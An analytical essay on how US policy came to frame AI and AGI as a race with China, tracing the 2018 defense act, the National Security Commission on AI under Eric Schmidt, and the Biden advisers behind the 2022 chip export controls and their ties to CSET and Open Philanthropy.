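The military premise is easier to document. In August 2018, President Trump signed the annual defense policy act, which required the Defense Department to develop AI and move it into operational use. The act gave the secretary of defense a year to appoint a senior official to coordinate the work (Inside Global Tech, 2018). The Pentagon had already hired Google in 2017 to help analyze drone footage, though Google declined to renew the contract after many employees objected. The department's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer.

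The military wanted AI well before AGI became a serious topic in Washington, but that doesn't mean being first matters much. Graylin points out that the Pentagon can take more than 12 months to approve a model for sensitive work, and cites reports that it used a 20-month-old model to plan recent operations in Iran. A three-month lead gives little military advantage if the new model takes a year to reach the battlefield.

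Someone who believes in the race would reply that AGI is different, because a system that can do AI research would keep widening its own lead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists this claim as a common part of the "dominance doctrine", the view that the first to build superintelligence gains overwhelming power. The reply may be correct, but it relies on a theory about AGI that evidence about drones and targeting software can't establish.

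### The coalition against China

People also usually cite the 2018 defense act as evidence that the two parties had united against China. In the act, Congress called long-term competition with China "a principal priority" for the country and banned the government and its contractors from doing business with the Chinese telecom companies Huawei and ZTE. The act passed 87 to 10 in the Senate and 359 to 54 in the House, according to Senator Jack Reed in *Reed Floor Speech on FY2019 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA)*. MPR News (2018) said it reflected Defense Secretary Jim Mattis's shift from fighting terrorism to competing with China and Russia.

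These numbers overstate the agreement, because the act authorized $717 billion in defense spending, which gave legislators with no view on China plenty of reasons to vote for it. The act's new rules on screening foreign investment are better evidence. According to the *Senator Scott Armed Services and Veterans Report*, published by the senator's office, the Senate Banking Committee had unanimously approved a very similar text on its own.

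Agreement about China didn't settle how to respond to it. According to Washington Examiner's *Congress sends $717 billion defense policy bill to Trump’s desk*, the Senate tried to restore penalties on ZTE for violating sanctions on Iran and North Korea. This would have sunk a deal between Trump and China, and lawmakers dropped the measure after the White House objected. ICAS's *The NDAA chill to US-China Strategic Ties* rejected the premise of rivalry altogether, objecting that it was "not fated" that the two countries would become strategic competitors.

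The coalition formed around military power, trade and telecom equipment four years before ChatGPT, so AI companies' talk of AGI cannot have created it. It is less certain whether the coalition would have turned to AGI without those companies, but it did turn to AI. Arbel and Tokson quote Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, on how to beat China in the AI race, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, on the danger that falling behind China on AI would mean falling behind "everywhere".

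### Rewards for mentioning China

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer about an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." People who wanted money for research, chip factories or the Pentagon had a reason to describe their projects as answers to China, whatever they privately thought. An incentive like this works on everyone, so this part of the argument depends least on who was in charge.

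It is also the hardest part to measure. If a staffer adds a paragraph about China to a bill on job training, the paragraph shows what the staffer thought would win votes but may not reflect anyone's fears. Counting such references therefore exaggerates how much fear of China moved people. Sacks's rule also has exceptions. The Pentagon's AI budget request more than doubled in three years, but the National Security Commission on AI had asked for a fivefold increase, citing competition with China. And Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes national security experts who unsuccessfully opposed the Trump administration's decision to resume sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China.

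### Was China racing to AGI?

On the public evidence, the Chinese government does not meet Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition of a country racing to AGI. The AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI. Modelled on a 2015 plan for the internet, it aims to spread AI through existing industries, and its most urgent priorities are the economy and the country's demographic problems. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does mention AGI but commits the country only to "explore development paths" for it. The state planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", according to Transformer, so it may suggest something less dramatic than American readers assume.

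Company leaders are more ambitious. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. But they have much less to spend than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including the money from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. According to Graylin, China is building only a fraction of the AI infrastructure that the United States is. Chinese experts also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads an AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will achieve it and thinks AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world.

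Chinese models are close behind. Graylin wrote in spring 2026 that the gap with the American frontier, previously estimated at 12 to 14 months, had shrunk to two or three. The Chinese models released around that year's Lunar New Year performed within a few percent of the leading American ones, at about a tenth of the price. These comparisons leave out unreleased models.

A narrow gap does not prove that China is racing to AGI, because following is much easier than leading. Arbel and Tokson's best example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Chinese companies have also trained models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic documented more than 16 million exchanges with its models by three Chinese companies, through about 24,000 fraudulent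 accounts. A company can stay three months behind this way without a national project to reach AGI first.

A careful American official could reasonably have treated China as a serious and determined competitor. China had announced its AI ambitions in 2017. Its companies compete fiercely with each other, but Graylin concedes that the state can direct them when it thinks critical national interests are at stake. DeepSeek's progress surprised both governments, which suggests that it wasn't a state project, but also that Washington couldn't count on foreseeing the next advance. China has made no visible effort to pool computing power, but that may partly reflect a shortage of chips.

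Concluding that Beijing wanted AGI first in order to dominate the world takes several more steps, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's charge that the race is a fiction is more persuasive here. Rendall and colleagues compare the tech industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in the outcome exaggerated foreign threats. Chinese leaders may want much more than they say, but officials who believed this were relying on assumptions about Chinese intentions, not evidence they could show the public.

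Timing also weakens the claim that Washington was simply responding to evidence. The race frame took hold when China was further behind than it is now. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI warned that China could overtake the United States within a decade. Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Stanford, disagreed. *The Bridge Builder* (Northrop, 2022), a profile of Eric Schmidt, quotes Ding's view that the United States had "an enduring lead" and that there was "an incentive to trump up China's AI capabilities". Ding also doubted that AI would have a huge effect on national security or the economy within ten years, which now looks like a mistake, but he was right that China was not about to pull ahead. Because officials adopted the frame before the gap narrowed, the narrow gap of 2026 helps to explain only why the frame has lasted.

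### The commission and its chairman

The National Security Commission on AI (2018–2021) doesn't fit easily into either explanation. It was an official body of 15 members with a duty to advise Congress and the president, but it was also a vehicle for its billionaire chairman, who had friends throughout the government.

Joni Ernst, a Republican, and Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democrat, proposed the commission in the U.S. Senate's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018), and Congress created it through that year's defense act. Northrop points out that Congress did not name China in setting up the commission, yet the final report named China more than 600 times. This contrast is somewhat misleading as evidence of Schmidt's influence, because the same act made competition with China a principal priority, and any chair would have known that Congress was worried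 about it. CNAS's *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone* (2018), a think tank commentary from the month of the signing, already described the act's sections on AI as reflecting concern about China.

As chief executive of Google, Schmidt had wanted the company to stay in China even after a major cyberattack in 2009. Northrop dates his shift to a more hawkish view to between 2018 and 2021, so it probably happened while he was running the commission. Schmidt himself pointed to China's stated goals in AI, quantum computing and robotics. His work in Washington may have shaped his views as much as he shaped policy there, and another technology executive who sat through the same briefings might well have reached the same view.

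Robert Work, the vice chair and a former deputy secretary of defense, is an obvious substitute for Schmidt. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that "we must win the AI competition" that was intensifying the rivalry with China. They called China an AI peer in many areas, and suggested that the United States should race "together with partners" on goals such as discovering vaccines. The other commissioners agreed in a unanimous vote, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who deliberate together under one chair for two years do not reach their conclusions independently. Some commissioners were also executives at Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which stood to gain from more government spending on AI.

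Schmidt had a financial interest both in government spending on AI and in avoiding a complete break with China. During his time as chairman, Schmidt and organizations linked to him invested in AI companies more than 50 times, according to a CNBC report quoted by Slashdot. A spokesperson said he had followed all the rules. Quartz reports that his private foundation also put $17 million in 2019 into a fund linked to a Chinese private equity group with AI companies in its portfolio.

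The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group that sued to open the commission's meetings and records, offered an alternative. It urged the commissioners to recommend binding limits on AI before the technology outran regulation. Winters (2022), writing for the group in *Playing Both Sides*, complains that the commissioners instead "paid lip service" to privacy and accountability. A commission with fewer executives and more civil liberties lawyers might have said more about harms at home. It seems much less likely that it would have described AI as a danger the United States and China shared, because even the commission's critics were not asking for that.

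Schmidt made the most difference to how far the message spread. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Northrop that government reports usually end up on a shelf and that this one did not, partly "because of who wrote it". The commission drafted its own legislative texts, and 54 of them had become law by June 2022. Paul Lekas, a former staff member, said its work "redirected the conversation around AI in a geopolitical sense". Some of those laws had little to do with China. The 19 recommendations that went into the 2021 defense act included testing recruits' computational thinking and training human resources staff to find people with AI skills, according to The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*.

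In 2020 Schmidt assembled a group to write a China technology strategy for the next administration, and two of its members later joined that administration. When the commission closed, he founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue its work, and about a dozen of the commission's staff moved there. Few other people had the money to do this. Without Schmidt, a commission would probably still have told Congress that the United States was competing with China over AI, but fewer people would have listened and the message might have faded sooner.

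### When choices harden into structure

An official who joined the government in 2022 found a law that made China the priority, dozens of provisions based on the commission's texts, a growing Pentagon budget for AI and a well-funded organization that existed to keep the issue alive. To that official, these were established facts about Washington, although each was the result of a decision someone had made a few years before.

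The structural explanation is therefore stronger the later it starts. An explanation that starts in 2022 can include laws, committees and budgets that would have constrained anyone in charge, while one that starts in 2016 has only China's growth and the lack of a world government, which are compatible with several different American policies. Capoccia and Kelemen's account of critical junctures would lead us to expect this pattern.

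One can also trace any choice back to some earlier pressure. Ernst, Cortez Masto and Mattis were responding to things they hadn't chosen, including China's rising military spending and its 2017 plan for AI. It therefore helps to ask whether the decision was close. Congress passed the 2018 act easily, and there is no sign that the proposal for an AI commission met serious opposition. Replacing one senator or one defense secretary would probably have changed little. "Hardened agency" is a fair description of what happened, but the agency belonged to hundreds of people who mostly agreed with each other.

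### From AI to AGI

These forces explain the race language very well. By 2021 Congress, the Pentagon and a bipartisan commission all described AI as a contest with China, and ambitious people had strong reasons to do the same. Critics objected early but made no difference, and the language evidently caught on without a defined goal. The Intercept (2019) asked how the United States would "beat" China, and at what. Justin Sherman, then at the Atlantic Council, told Northrop that it makes little sense to call China's use of AI awful and then race China, since runners in a race are heading for the same place.

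The executive summary of the *Final Report* of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) says that AI "is not a single technology breakthrough" and that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon". The commission wanted to win a long competition across many technologies. Less than four years later, in November 2024, another commission that advises Congress recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

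The forces described so far changed little between those dates. At both, there was no authority above states, both parties distrusted China, and mentioning China helped to pass bills. The technology had changed, after the release of ChatGPT, and so had the arguments about AGI that officials were hearing. Officials could not learn from technical progress alone what AGI would mean. Many of them could have gone on dismissing it, since, as Rendall and colleagues observe, policymakers without experience of superintelligence are likely to regard it as science fiction. So even if progress in AI was coming anyway, as a defender of the structural explanation can say, the old rivalry may not have been enough to make officials see AGI as a race.

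Officials who took AGI seriously could reach different conclusions about it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* contrasts the dominance doctrine with an "extinction doctrine", which largely shares its forecasts of rapid progress but holds that humans will lose control of superintelligence. On that view, it matters much less which country builds it first. Existing institutions favored the dominance doctrine, because the Pentagon and the congressional committees on China already had staff, money and habits for dealing with a rival, while no office of similar weight dealt with a danger that both countries shared. That made the dominance doctrine easier to adopt, but it didn't rule out the other view. Washington had treated nuclear weapons as both a race and a shared danger, and had built institutions for both.

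These forces did even less to determine policy. The commission that played a large part in spreading the race language did not want a complete break with China. Its final report, quoted by Jodi Xu Klein in the South China Morning Post, concluded that the United States could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce". The commissioners favored tighter controls on chip-making equipment, but the restrictions of October 2022 went much further.

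## How much turned on President Biden's national security advisers?

The October 2022 restrictions went well beyond what the commission had proposed, mostly because of a handful of officials in Biden's White House. Jake Sullivan was the national security adviser, and Tarun Chhabra directed technology policy on his staff. Ben Buchanan, Saif Khan and Jason Matheny also worked on AI in the White House.

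### Where the policy came from

Matheny was the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that began in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. Chhabra, Buchanan and Khan worked there. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future* traces the chip controls to papers that the three wrote in 2020, before Biden's election. A report that Chhabra coauthored recommended that the United States and its allies agree on terms for exporting advanced AI chips to China. Khan argued for controls on the machines that make chips, so that China would keep depending on democracies for the best chips. Buchanan identified computing power as a key input to AI and warned that Washington was running out of time to restrict China's access to it.

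Buchanan's reasons were technical. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he says the "scaling laws" convinced him between 2018 and 2020. These are consistent patterns in how AI models improve as developers train them with more computing power. A 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic measured the effect, and OpenAI's GPT-3 demonstrated it a few months later. If progress depends on computing power, a government that controls the supply of chips has some control over a rival's progress.

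By 2021 some of these officials wanted to go further than Khan's plan. Limits on chip-making machines would stop China from building its own version of Nvidia, but Chinese developers could still buy Nvidia's best chips, so the officials set out to block those purchases too. They needed the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. Soon after Alan Estevez took charge of the controls there in the spring of 2022, Chhabra and Matheny told him over breakfast that they were planning something big. Estevez recalls that the White House wanted to restrict more items, while Commerce preferred a more tailored approach. He told WIRED that he and Chhabra "argued all the time", but they agreed on the direction.

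Sullivan did more than give approval. Buchanan says Sullivan "gave us a lot of rope" while COVID, Afghanistan and Ukraine occupied most senior officials. But Sullivan had also created the directorate that Chhabra ran, and he says in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* that he decided early on to take personal responsibility for technology and China strategy, whatever else was happening.

### September and October 2022

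Sullivan announced the new approach on September 16, 2022, in a speech to Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), he said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", staying only a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies as foundational as advanced chips.

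The change makes the gap in chip power widen with each generation. Suppose each generation of chips is twice as powerful as the one before. Under the old approach, the limit rises as the technology improves, so a country two generations behind always has chips one-quarter as powerful as the best. If the limit stays fixed, then after three more generations that country is five behind, and its chips are only 1/32 as powerful as the best. It can get better chips only by making them itself or smuggling them in.

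Sullivan said very little about AI that day and did not mention AGI. He listed AI with microelectronics and quantum information systems as one of several computing technologies, and computing was one of three priorities, alongside biotechnology and clean energy. He cited Russia, which had resorted to using dishwasher chips in military equipment after the United States and its allies imposed export controls over the invasion of Ukraine, and concluded that such controls could hurt an adversary and weaken its forces over time. Two weeks later, in Brookings' *Global China* (2022), Chhabra spoke of the need to "extend absolute advantage" and also mentioned AI only in passing.

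The administration had begun to act before the speech. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* dates the first disclosure of limits on Nvidia's and AMD's chips to September 1. The full rules, which followed on October 7, required a hard-to-get license to sell China advanced chips or the tools for making them. Sheehan (2022), in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, judged that they would largely deprive China of the computing power it needed to train AI at scale. Officially, the rules were meant to slow China's military modernization and limit surveillance that violated human rights.

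### What the advisers believed about AGI

The controls came a month before ChatGPT, so excitement about ChatGPT can't explain them. It is harder to establish what the advisers privately expected from AI, because most of the evidence comes from interviews they gave in 2025 and 2026, when having foreseen AGI would make them look good.

Some of the former officials who spoke to WIRED said they had AGI explicitly in mind. Others worried about particular uses of AI, such as automated hacking or the design of biological weapons. Others cited a concern that had little to do with AI, raised by a report that a Chinese company may have used American software to design chips for a supercomputer that helped to develop hypersonic missiles. Some also feared that a powerful AI system could help to build still more powerful ones and leave competitors permanently behind, which amounts to a belief that AI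 could give a decisive strategic advantage.

Buchanan maintains that the controls made sense without any assumptions about AGI, since the same chips can be used to model nuclear weapons. Chhabra is more candid about that argument in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He says that the development of language models was "a big focus" in 2022, but that nuclear modeling was the easiest thing for people to understand. He adds that such modeling doesn't use chips on a scale that export controls would really affect. If he is right, the public argument was true but can't explain why the controls were so broad, so their breadth must have been based on some belief about the future of AI.

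It need not have been a belief about AGI, however. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, Sullivan says that even before ChatGPT his team was convinced that AI would transform "basically everything" and that computing power was central to it. Estevez thought military planners would prefer an adversary with worse technology whether or not AI was about to reach a turning point. When he asked Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar controls on chip-making tools, he simply argued that AI was the future.

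Transformer dates the administration's growing concern about AGI to the months after ChatGPT. But The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy* describes an exercise that Sullivan organized in 2022 on how an AI arms race with China might unfold, possibly including the arrival of AGI. The details are classified, so it is impossible to tell how prominent AGI was in the exercise. A few officials probably took AGI seriously before the controls, and many more did afterward.

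In the summer of 2025 Sullivan told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that transformative AI within a few years was a distinct possibility, not an inevitability, and that governments should plan for it. He said the competition with China would have no end state in which one side "just wins." Later in the conversation he raised the question of who would develop AGI first and said he wanted the United States to win that race. By Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, the remark about end states describes ordinary competition and the remark about developing AGI first describes an AGI race. Sullivan seems to have held both views, and his policy was compatible with either.

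### The later rules

Nvidia soon found a way around the first controls, which restricted chips partly by interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. This speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. The threshold was 600 gigabytes per second. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, Nvidia designed the A800 to exchange data at 400 and the H800 at 300, so that it could sell chips in China that were still useful for AI.

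In October 2023 the administration added both chips to the controlled list and began to use a new measure, performance density, which is processing power per unit of chip area. Buchanan wishes the administration had used this measure from the start. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, warned Nvidia that if it redesigned another chip to get around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". In December 2024 the administration restricted more chip-making tools and many more Chinese companies.

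An official who had never thought about AGI could have supported these extensions just to make the first rules work. In January 2025, the administration took a larger step with the AI diffusion rule. It extended controls from China to the rest of the world, partly to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips in other countries. It also covered the weights of advanced models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Programmable Mutter's *America's plan to control global AI* connects the strategy to a widespread belief in Washington and Silicon Valley that AGI was close. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

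### What Axios reported, and the talks with China

Sullivan called two Axios reporters days before he left office. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), they wrote that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America won an "AI arms race". They added that every background conversation with senior Biden officials had come back to China. According to the reporters, the officials worried about misinformation and lost jobs but calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead, and basically said that "nothing else matters".

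That sentence is now standard evidence about the administration, but it is weaker than it looks. The reporters were summarizing unnamed officials and didn't attribute it to Sullivan. In the same article, Sullivan urged Trump to try to work with Xi Jinping on a global framework for AI, as the world had done for nuclear weapons. Still, the officials had little reason to exaggerate their hawkishness when speaking anonymously, so the account is fair evidence that China came first.

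The same people also negotiated with China. In May 2024 American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on the risks of AI. Chhabra helped to lead the American delegation, and the Chinese side used the meeting to object to American restrictions. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office. In November 2024, in Peru, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Sullivan calls this their first substantive joint statement about the security risks of AI.

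Sullivan considers this the easiest agreement available, and it took a year to persuade Beijing to accept it. Beijing's reluctance counts in the advisers' favor, since they could not cooperate alone. But although Sullivan and his colleagues took the shared danger seriously, they never gave it as much priority as competition with China. The first talks came 19 months after the controls, and by the end of 2024 the administration had issued three rounds of chip rules and agreed with China on one sentence.

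### Other policies they could have chosen

The most realistic alternative was the narrower controls that Commerce preferred. The department had the expertise to write them, and a president worried about American companies could easily have been receptive. Raimondo later called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand" and described export controls as speed bumps. If Sullivan had sided with Commerce, China would still have faced new limits in 2022, but on fewer products.

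Another option was Khan's original proposal to restrict the machines but keep selling the chips. This would have kept Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers and been much harder to describe as an attempt to stop China from building advanced AI. Its supporters abandoned it by choice, because they came to think that dependence was no longer enough.

The administration could also legally have allowed sales for civilian purposes and banned only those to the military. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that there was no meaningful way to enforce this, because Chinese policy deliberately ties technology companies to the armed forces. The Cairo Review, however, describes the companies that build China's most advanced models as civilian firms with little or no connection to the military. Both could be right, since a civilian company can come under pressure to help the army later.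 Sullivan therefore had good reason to doubt that the narrower ban could be enforced.

Harsher policies were also possible. Buchanan, who calls his view "maximalist", wanted to ban sales of chip-making equipment to all of China, including equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. Sullivan instead negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands, which agreed to parallel controls in January 2023. Replacing Sullivan with one of his staff might therefore have produced a stricter policy.

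Pairing the controls with an early safety channel is the most interesting alternative for the question of framing. Sullivan knew cooperation was possible in principle. He says he wanted to reserve space for it from the beginning, and he had the authority to propose talks. It is much less clear that China would have accepted. Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 sharply raised tensions, as did the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. The strategic channel between Sullivan and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, dates from May 2023, according to Chivvis (2026).

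Even so, Biden did not need China's agreement to propose talks on the dangers of advanced AI, and could have done so when the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022. Officials had spent months considering how the controls could go wrong. They worried that China might retaliate against Apple or cut off critical minerals, and that the controls would speed up China's own chip industry. WIRED's list of their concerns does not include losing cooperation on AI safety. An early offer would probably have achieved little in Beijing at first, but it would have given Washington a public account of AI as a shared danger before ChatGPT prompted others to look for one.

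### Would other advisers have done the same?

Almost any administration would have imposed some controls. The first Trump administration imposed several, none of which required a theory about advanced AI. In 2019 it added Huawei to the Entity List, which barred American suppliers from selling to the company without a license. In 2020 it also applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei. That rule lets the United States restrict goods made abroad with American technology, and Estevez says that officials later used it "like candy". The administration also listed SMIC, a leading Chinese chipmaker, and worked with the Netherlands to keep the most advanced chip-making machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces, out of China.

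Both parties in Congress also welcomed the Biden controls, and Republicans wanted more, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Sullivan now describes his policy as an extension of Trump's, which suits him because a policy with bipartisan origins is easier to defend. But the precedents were real, and they suggest that targeted controls, at least, did not depend on Sullivan and his staff.

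The ban on selling advanced AI chips to an entire country seems to have depended on these particular advisers. Trump's first-term measures had mostly targeted individual companies or particular machines. Going further took people who understood the chip supply chain, believed in scaling before most of Washington had heard of it, and could steer a proposal through several departments. Buchanan says such technical knowledge is worth far more than what the usual replacement would bring. He and the other former officials who told this story have an interest in saying so, but neither they nor their critics have named anyone outside the group who was preparing a similar ban in 2022.

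Without Biden's advisers, someone else might have restricted chip sales to China within a year or two, once ChatGPT had made the importance of AI obvious. But the controls, which Nvidia failed to stop in 2022, might have been impossible to impose later. Sullivan told The Verge that Nvidia was worth less than $400 billion when it objected to them. By late 2025 it was worth about $5 trillion, and its chief executive had persuaded Trump to allow more sales to China.

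The CSET group on Sullivan's staff may have been harder to replace than Sullivan himself. If Biden had not chosen Sullivan, he would likely have picked someone with similar views on China, though that person might have been too absorbed by Ukraine to spend much time on chips. Without the CSET group, Sullivan would still have wanted to compete with China on technology, but he would have had much less reason to focus on computing power for AI.

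Sullivan and his colleagues also overestimated how much circumstances would make later presidents keep their policy. Sullivan admits that his planning exercises assumed the controls would continue and that he never considered a president who would roll them back. Trump faced the same rivalry but let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China.

Congress and the commission were using the language of a race before Biden took office, so it did not depend on his advisers. The advisers mattered much more for policy. They influenced the AGI part of the framing indirectly. In 2022 they made the training of large AI models a matter of China policy, before most officials had an opinion about AGI, though they did not tell the public that China might reach AGI first. Buchanan is proud that when the world began paying attention to AI, the administration could say it had already taken some of the most important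 steps. Officials who began to worry about AGI in 2023 found a policy for keeping China behind, but no comparable policy for working with China to handle the danger.

### From the White House to Anthropic

Matheny left the administration in 2022 to run RAND, a research organization that often works for the government. Buchanan became a professor at Johns Hopkins University and advises Anthropic and other companies. Chhabra went to Anthropic to lead its national security policy.

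In December 2025 Chhabra testified for the company before a Senate subcommittee. His written statement, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), called for policies to keep "as large of a lead as possible", the phrase from Sullivan's speech three years earlier. He praised the first Trump administration for acting against Huawei and SMIC and for seeking limits on chip-making machines. He had been one of the main people who wrote the Biden administration's controls, but he said that administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough.

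He was much more open about powerful AI than he had been in 2022. At Brookings he had talked mainly about chips, supply chains and investment. Now he told senators that companies would build AI with transformative capabilities during the current presidential term, and that the country that led in AI would shape the century's global order. He divided the competition into three parts: building the best models, spreading them around the world, and adopting them at home. Buchanan gave nearly the same list to ChinaTalk that winter.

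Chhabra and Buchanan argued for restricting chips years before the public record shows either having any connection to Anthropic, so known ties to the company don't explain their position. Influence ran in both directions. Research by Anthropic's future founders helped to convince Buchanan that computing power was decisive, and he and his colleagues built a policy on that idea. Anthropic later hired one of them to defend the policy. The company has a commercial interest in denying chips to Chinese competitors, and senators should consider that when weighing Chhabra's advice.

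Much of the case for chip controls came from a few colleagues at one think tank, so the agreement among its advocates is weaker evidence than it appears. In 2025 a senator could have heard the case from a former White House official, a professor and an AI company, and mistaken it for a consensus among three independent groups.

### The case for the controls and the case against

Chhabra's best argument is to ask where China, which has talented engineers and plenty of electricity, would be if it had the chips too. In his Senate statement he estimated that the best American-designed AI chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that American companies' designs were produced in perhaps a hundred times the quantity. Sullivan points out that the head of DeepSeek has named access to computing power as the company's main constraint. Buchanan makes the more modest claim that the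 controls gave the United States time, and he says the country gets "zero points" if it wastes it.

Critics doubt that the advantage will last. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that treating chips as a permanent choke point is outdated, partly because smuggling is reportedly widespread and profitable. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* finds a contradiction in Sullivan's strategy. He promised a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on very few technologies, but also treated computing, AI, biotechnology and green technology as national security concerns. Sullivan replies that China could still buy many chips for gaming and other commercial uses.

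Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, raised a harder objection with Sullivan. Supporters first said the controls would deny China advanced weapons, then the best AI models, and finally that they would leave it with fewer AI systems at work in its economy. Labenz said this sounded like denying ordinary Chinese people the benefits of AI, and he compared it to the American oil embargo that preceded Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Sullivan answered that people who make this comparison usually also say the controls don't work. That is a fair reply to some critics but not to Labenz, who thinks the controls do work in the short term. The two criticisms are also compatible, because a policy can provoke a rival now and fail to contain it later.

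The Cairo Review blames the approach for raising the risk of war over Taiwan, where most of the best AI chips are made, and for blocking progress on international AI safety. "Blocking" is too strong, since the Geneva talks and the nuclear statement both came after the controls. The controls quite plausibly slowed and limited cooperation, though their effect is hard to separate from that of the balloon and Pelosi's visit.

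## Did safety advocates who backed export controls help to build the frame?

In The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo blames both Biden's officials and people who had worried about dangerous AI long before Washington did. He argues that the latter came up with the idea of controlling AI through chips and then used it against China. If he is right, some of the people who most feared a race to AGI helped to start one.

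### From dangerous AI to China

The original case for compute governance applied equally to a developer in California and one in Hangzhou. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 specialized chips, and cites experts who think the number could rise to millions by 2030. People can copy code and publish ideas, but chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity and come from a handful of factories. One or more governments could therefore find out who has enough chips to build a dangerous model, and set conditions on their use.

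Triolo traces the idea to AI alignment circles, the researchers who study how to make AI systems do what people intend. He singles out *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report in which Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and others considered how criminals, terrorists and governments might abuse AI. According to Triolo, it highlighted computing power as a key factor. He also thinks Nick Bostrom indirectly planted the idea, but a passage he quotes suggests otherwise. Bostrom thought a small group was more likely to make a critical breakthrough in algorithms than to gain a similar advantage by controlling most of the world's computing power. Others decided that chips were the way to a decisive strategic advantage.

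Triolo thinks the focus narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022, but the CSET papers behind the chip controls suggest that this happened earlier, at a think tank and before Biden's election. WIRED reports that the papers appeared in 2020, when Chhabra and his coauthors were already urging democracies to "forge a democratic way of AI".

The general version of compute governance continued alongside the version aimed at China. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any training run that used more than 10^26 calculations, a rule aimed mainly at American developers. RAND, then run by Jason Matheny, had a part in both. That month Matheny told colleagues that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices,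 secured influence*.

In a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Senator Ted Cruz complained that RAND had played "an outsized role" in drafting the order, which he said would discourage innovation and protect established companies. A RAND spokesperson said RAND had only made initial recommendations for some provisions. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office but at first left most of the chip controls in place. This is good evidence for the structural explanation, because many of the same people had offered Washington the same idea in two forms, and the one aimed at China outlasted the domestic one.

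### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated advanced AI as a possible threat to human survival.

Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million over five years, starting in January 2019, for reasons that were almost the opposite of an argument for racing. It wrote in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that security officials "are often overly focused on technological superiority", and warned that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races much worse. The foundation hoped that better advice would make officials more careful. It also listed ways the grant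 could go wrong, such as provoking premature regulation, but did not include the possibility that CSET's staff would help officials pursue superiority more effectively.

The staff list made that possibility foreseeable. Matheny had led the intelligence agencies' research organization, and William Hannas had been a leading CIA analyst of Chinese science and technology. Buchanan had written *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, a book on how one state's defensive hacking can look like preparation for an attack. Hiring people whom security officials respected was a sensible way to be heard in Washington, but it also meant that much of CSET's work would likely be about China.

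The list also counts against Triolo's claim that nobody tried to bring together people who understood China, supply chains and the technology industry before applying compute governance to China. CSET had at least expertise on China. Besides Hannas, it employed Helen Toner, who had lived in Beijing while studying Chinese AI. Triolo may still be right that the group knew too little about the chipmaking business.

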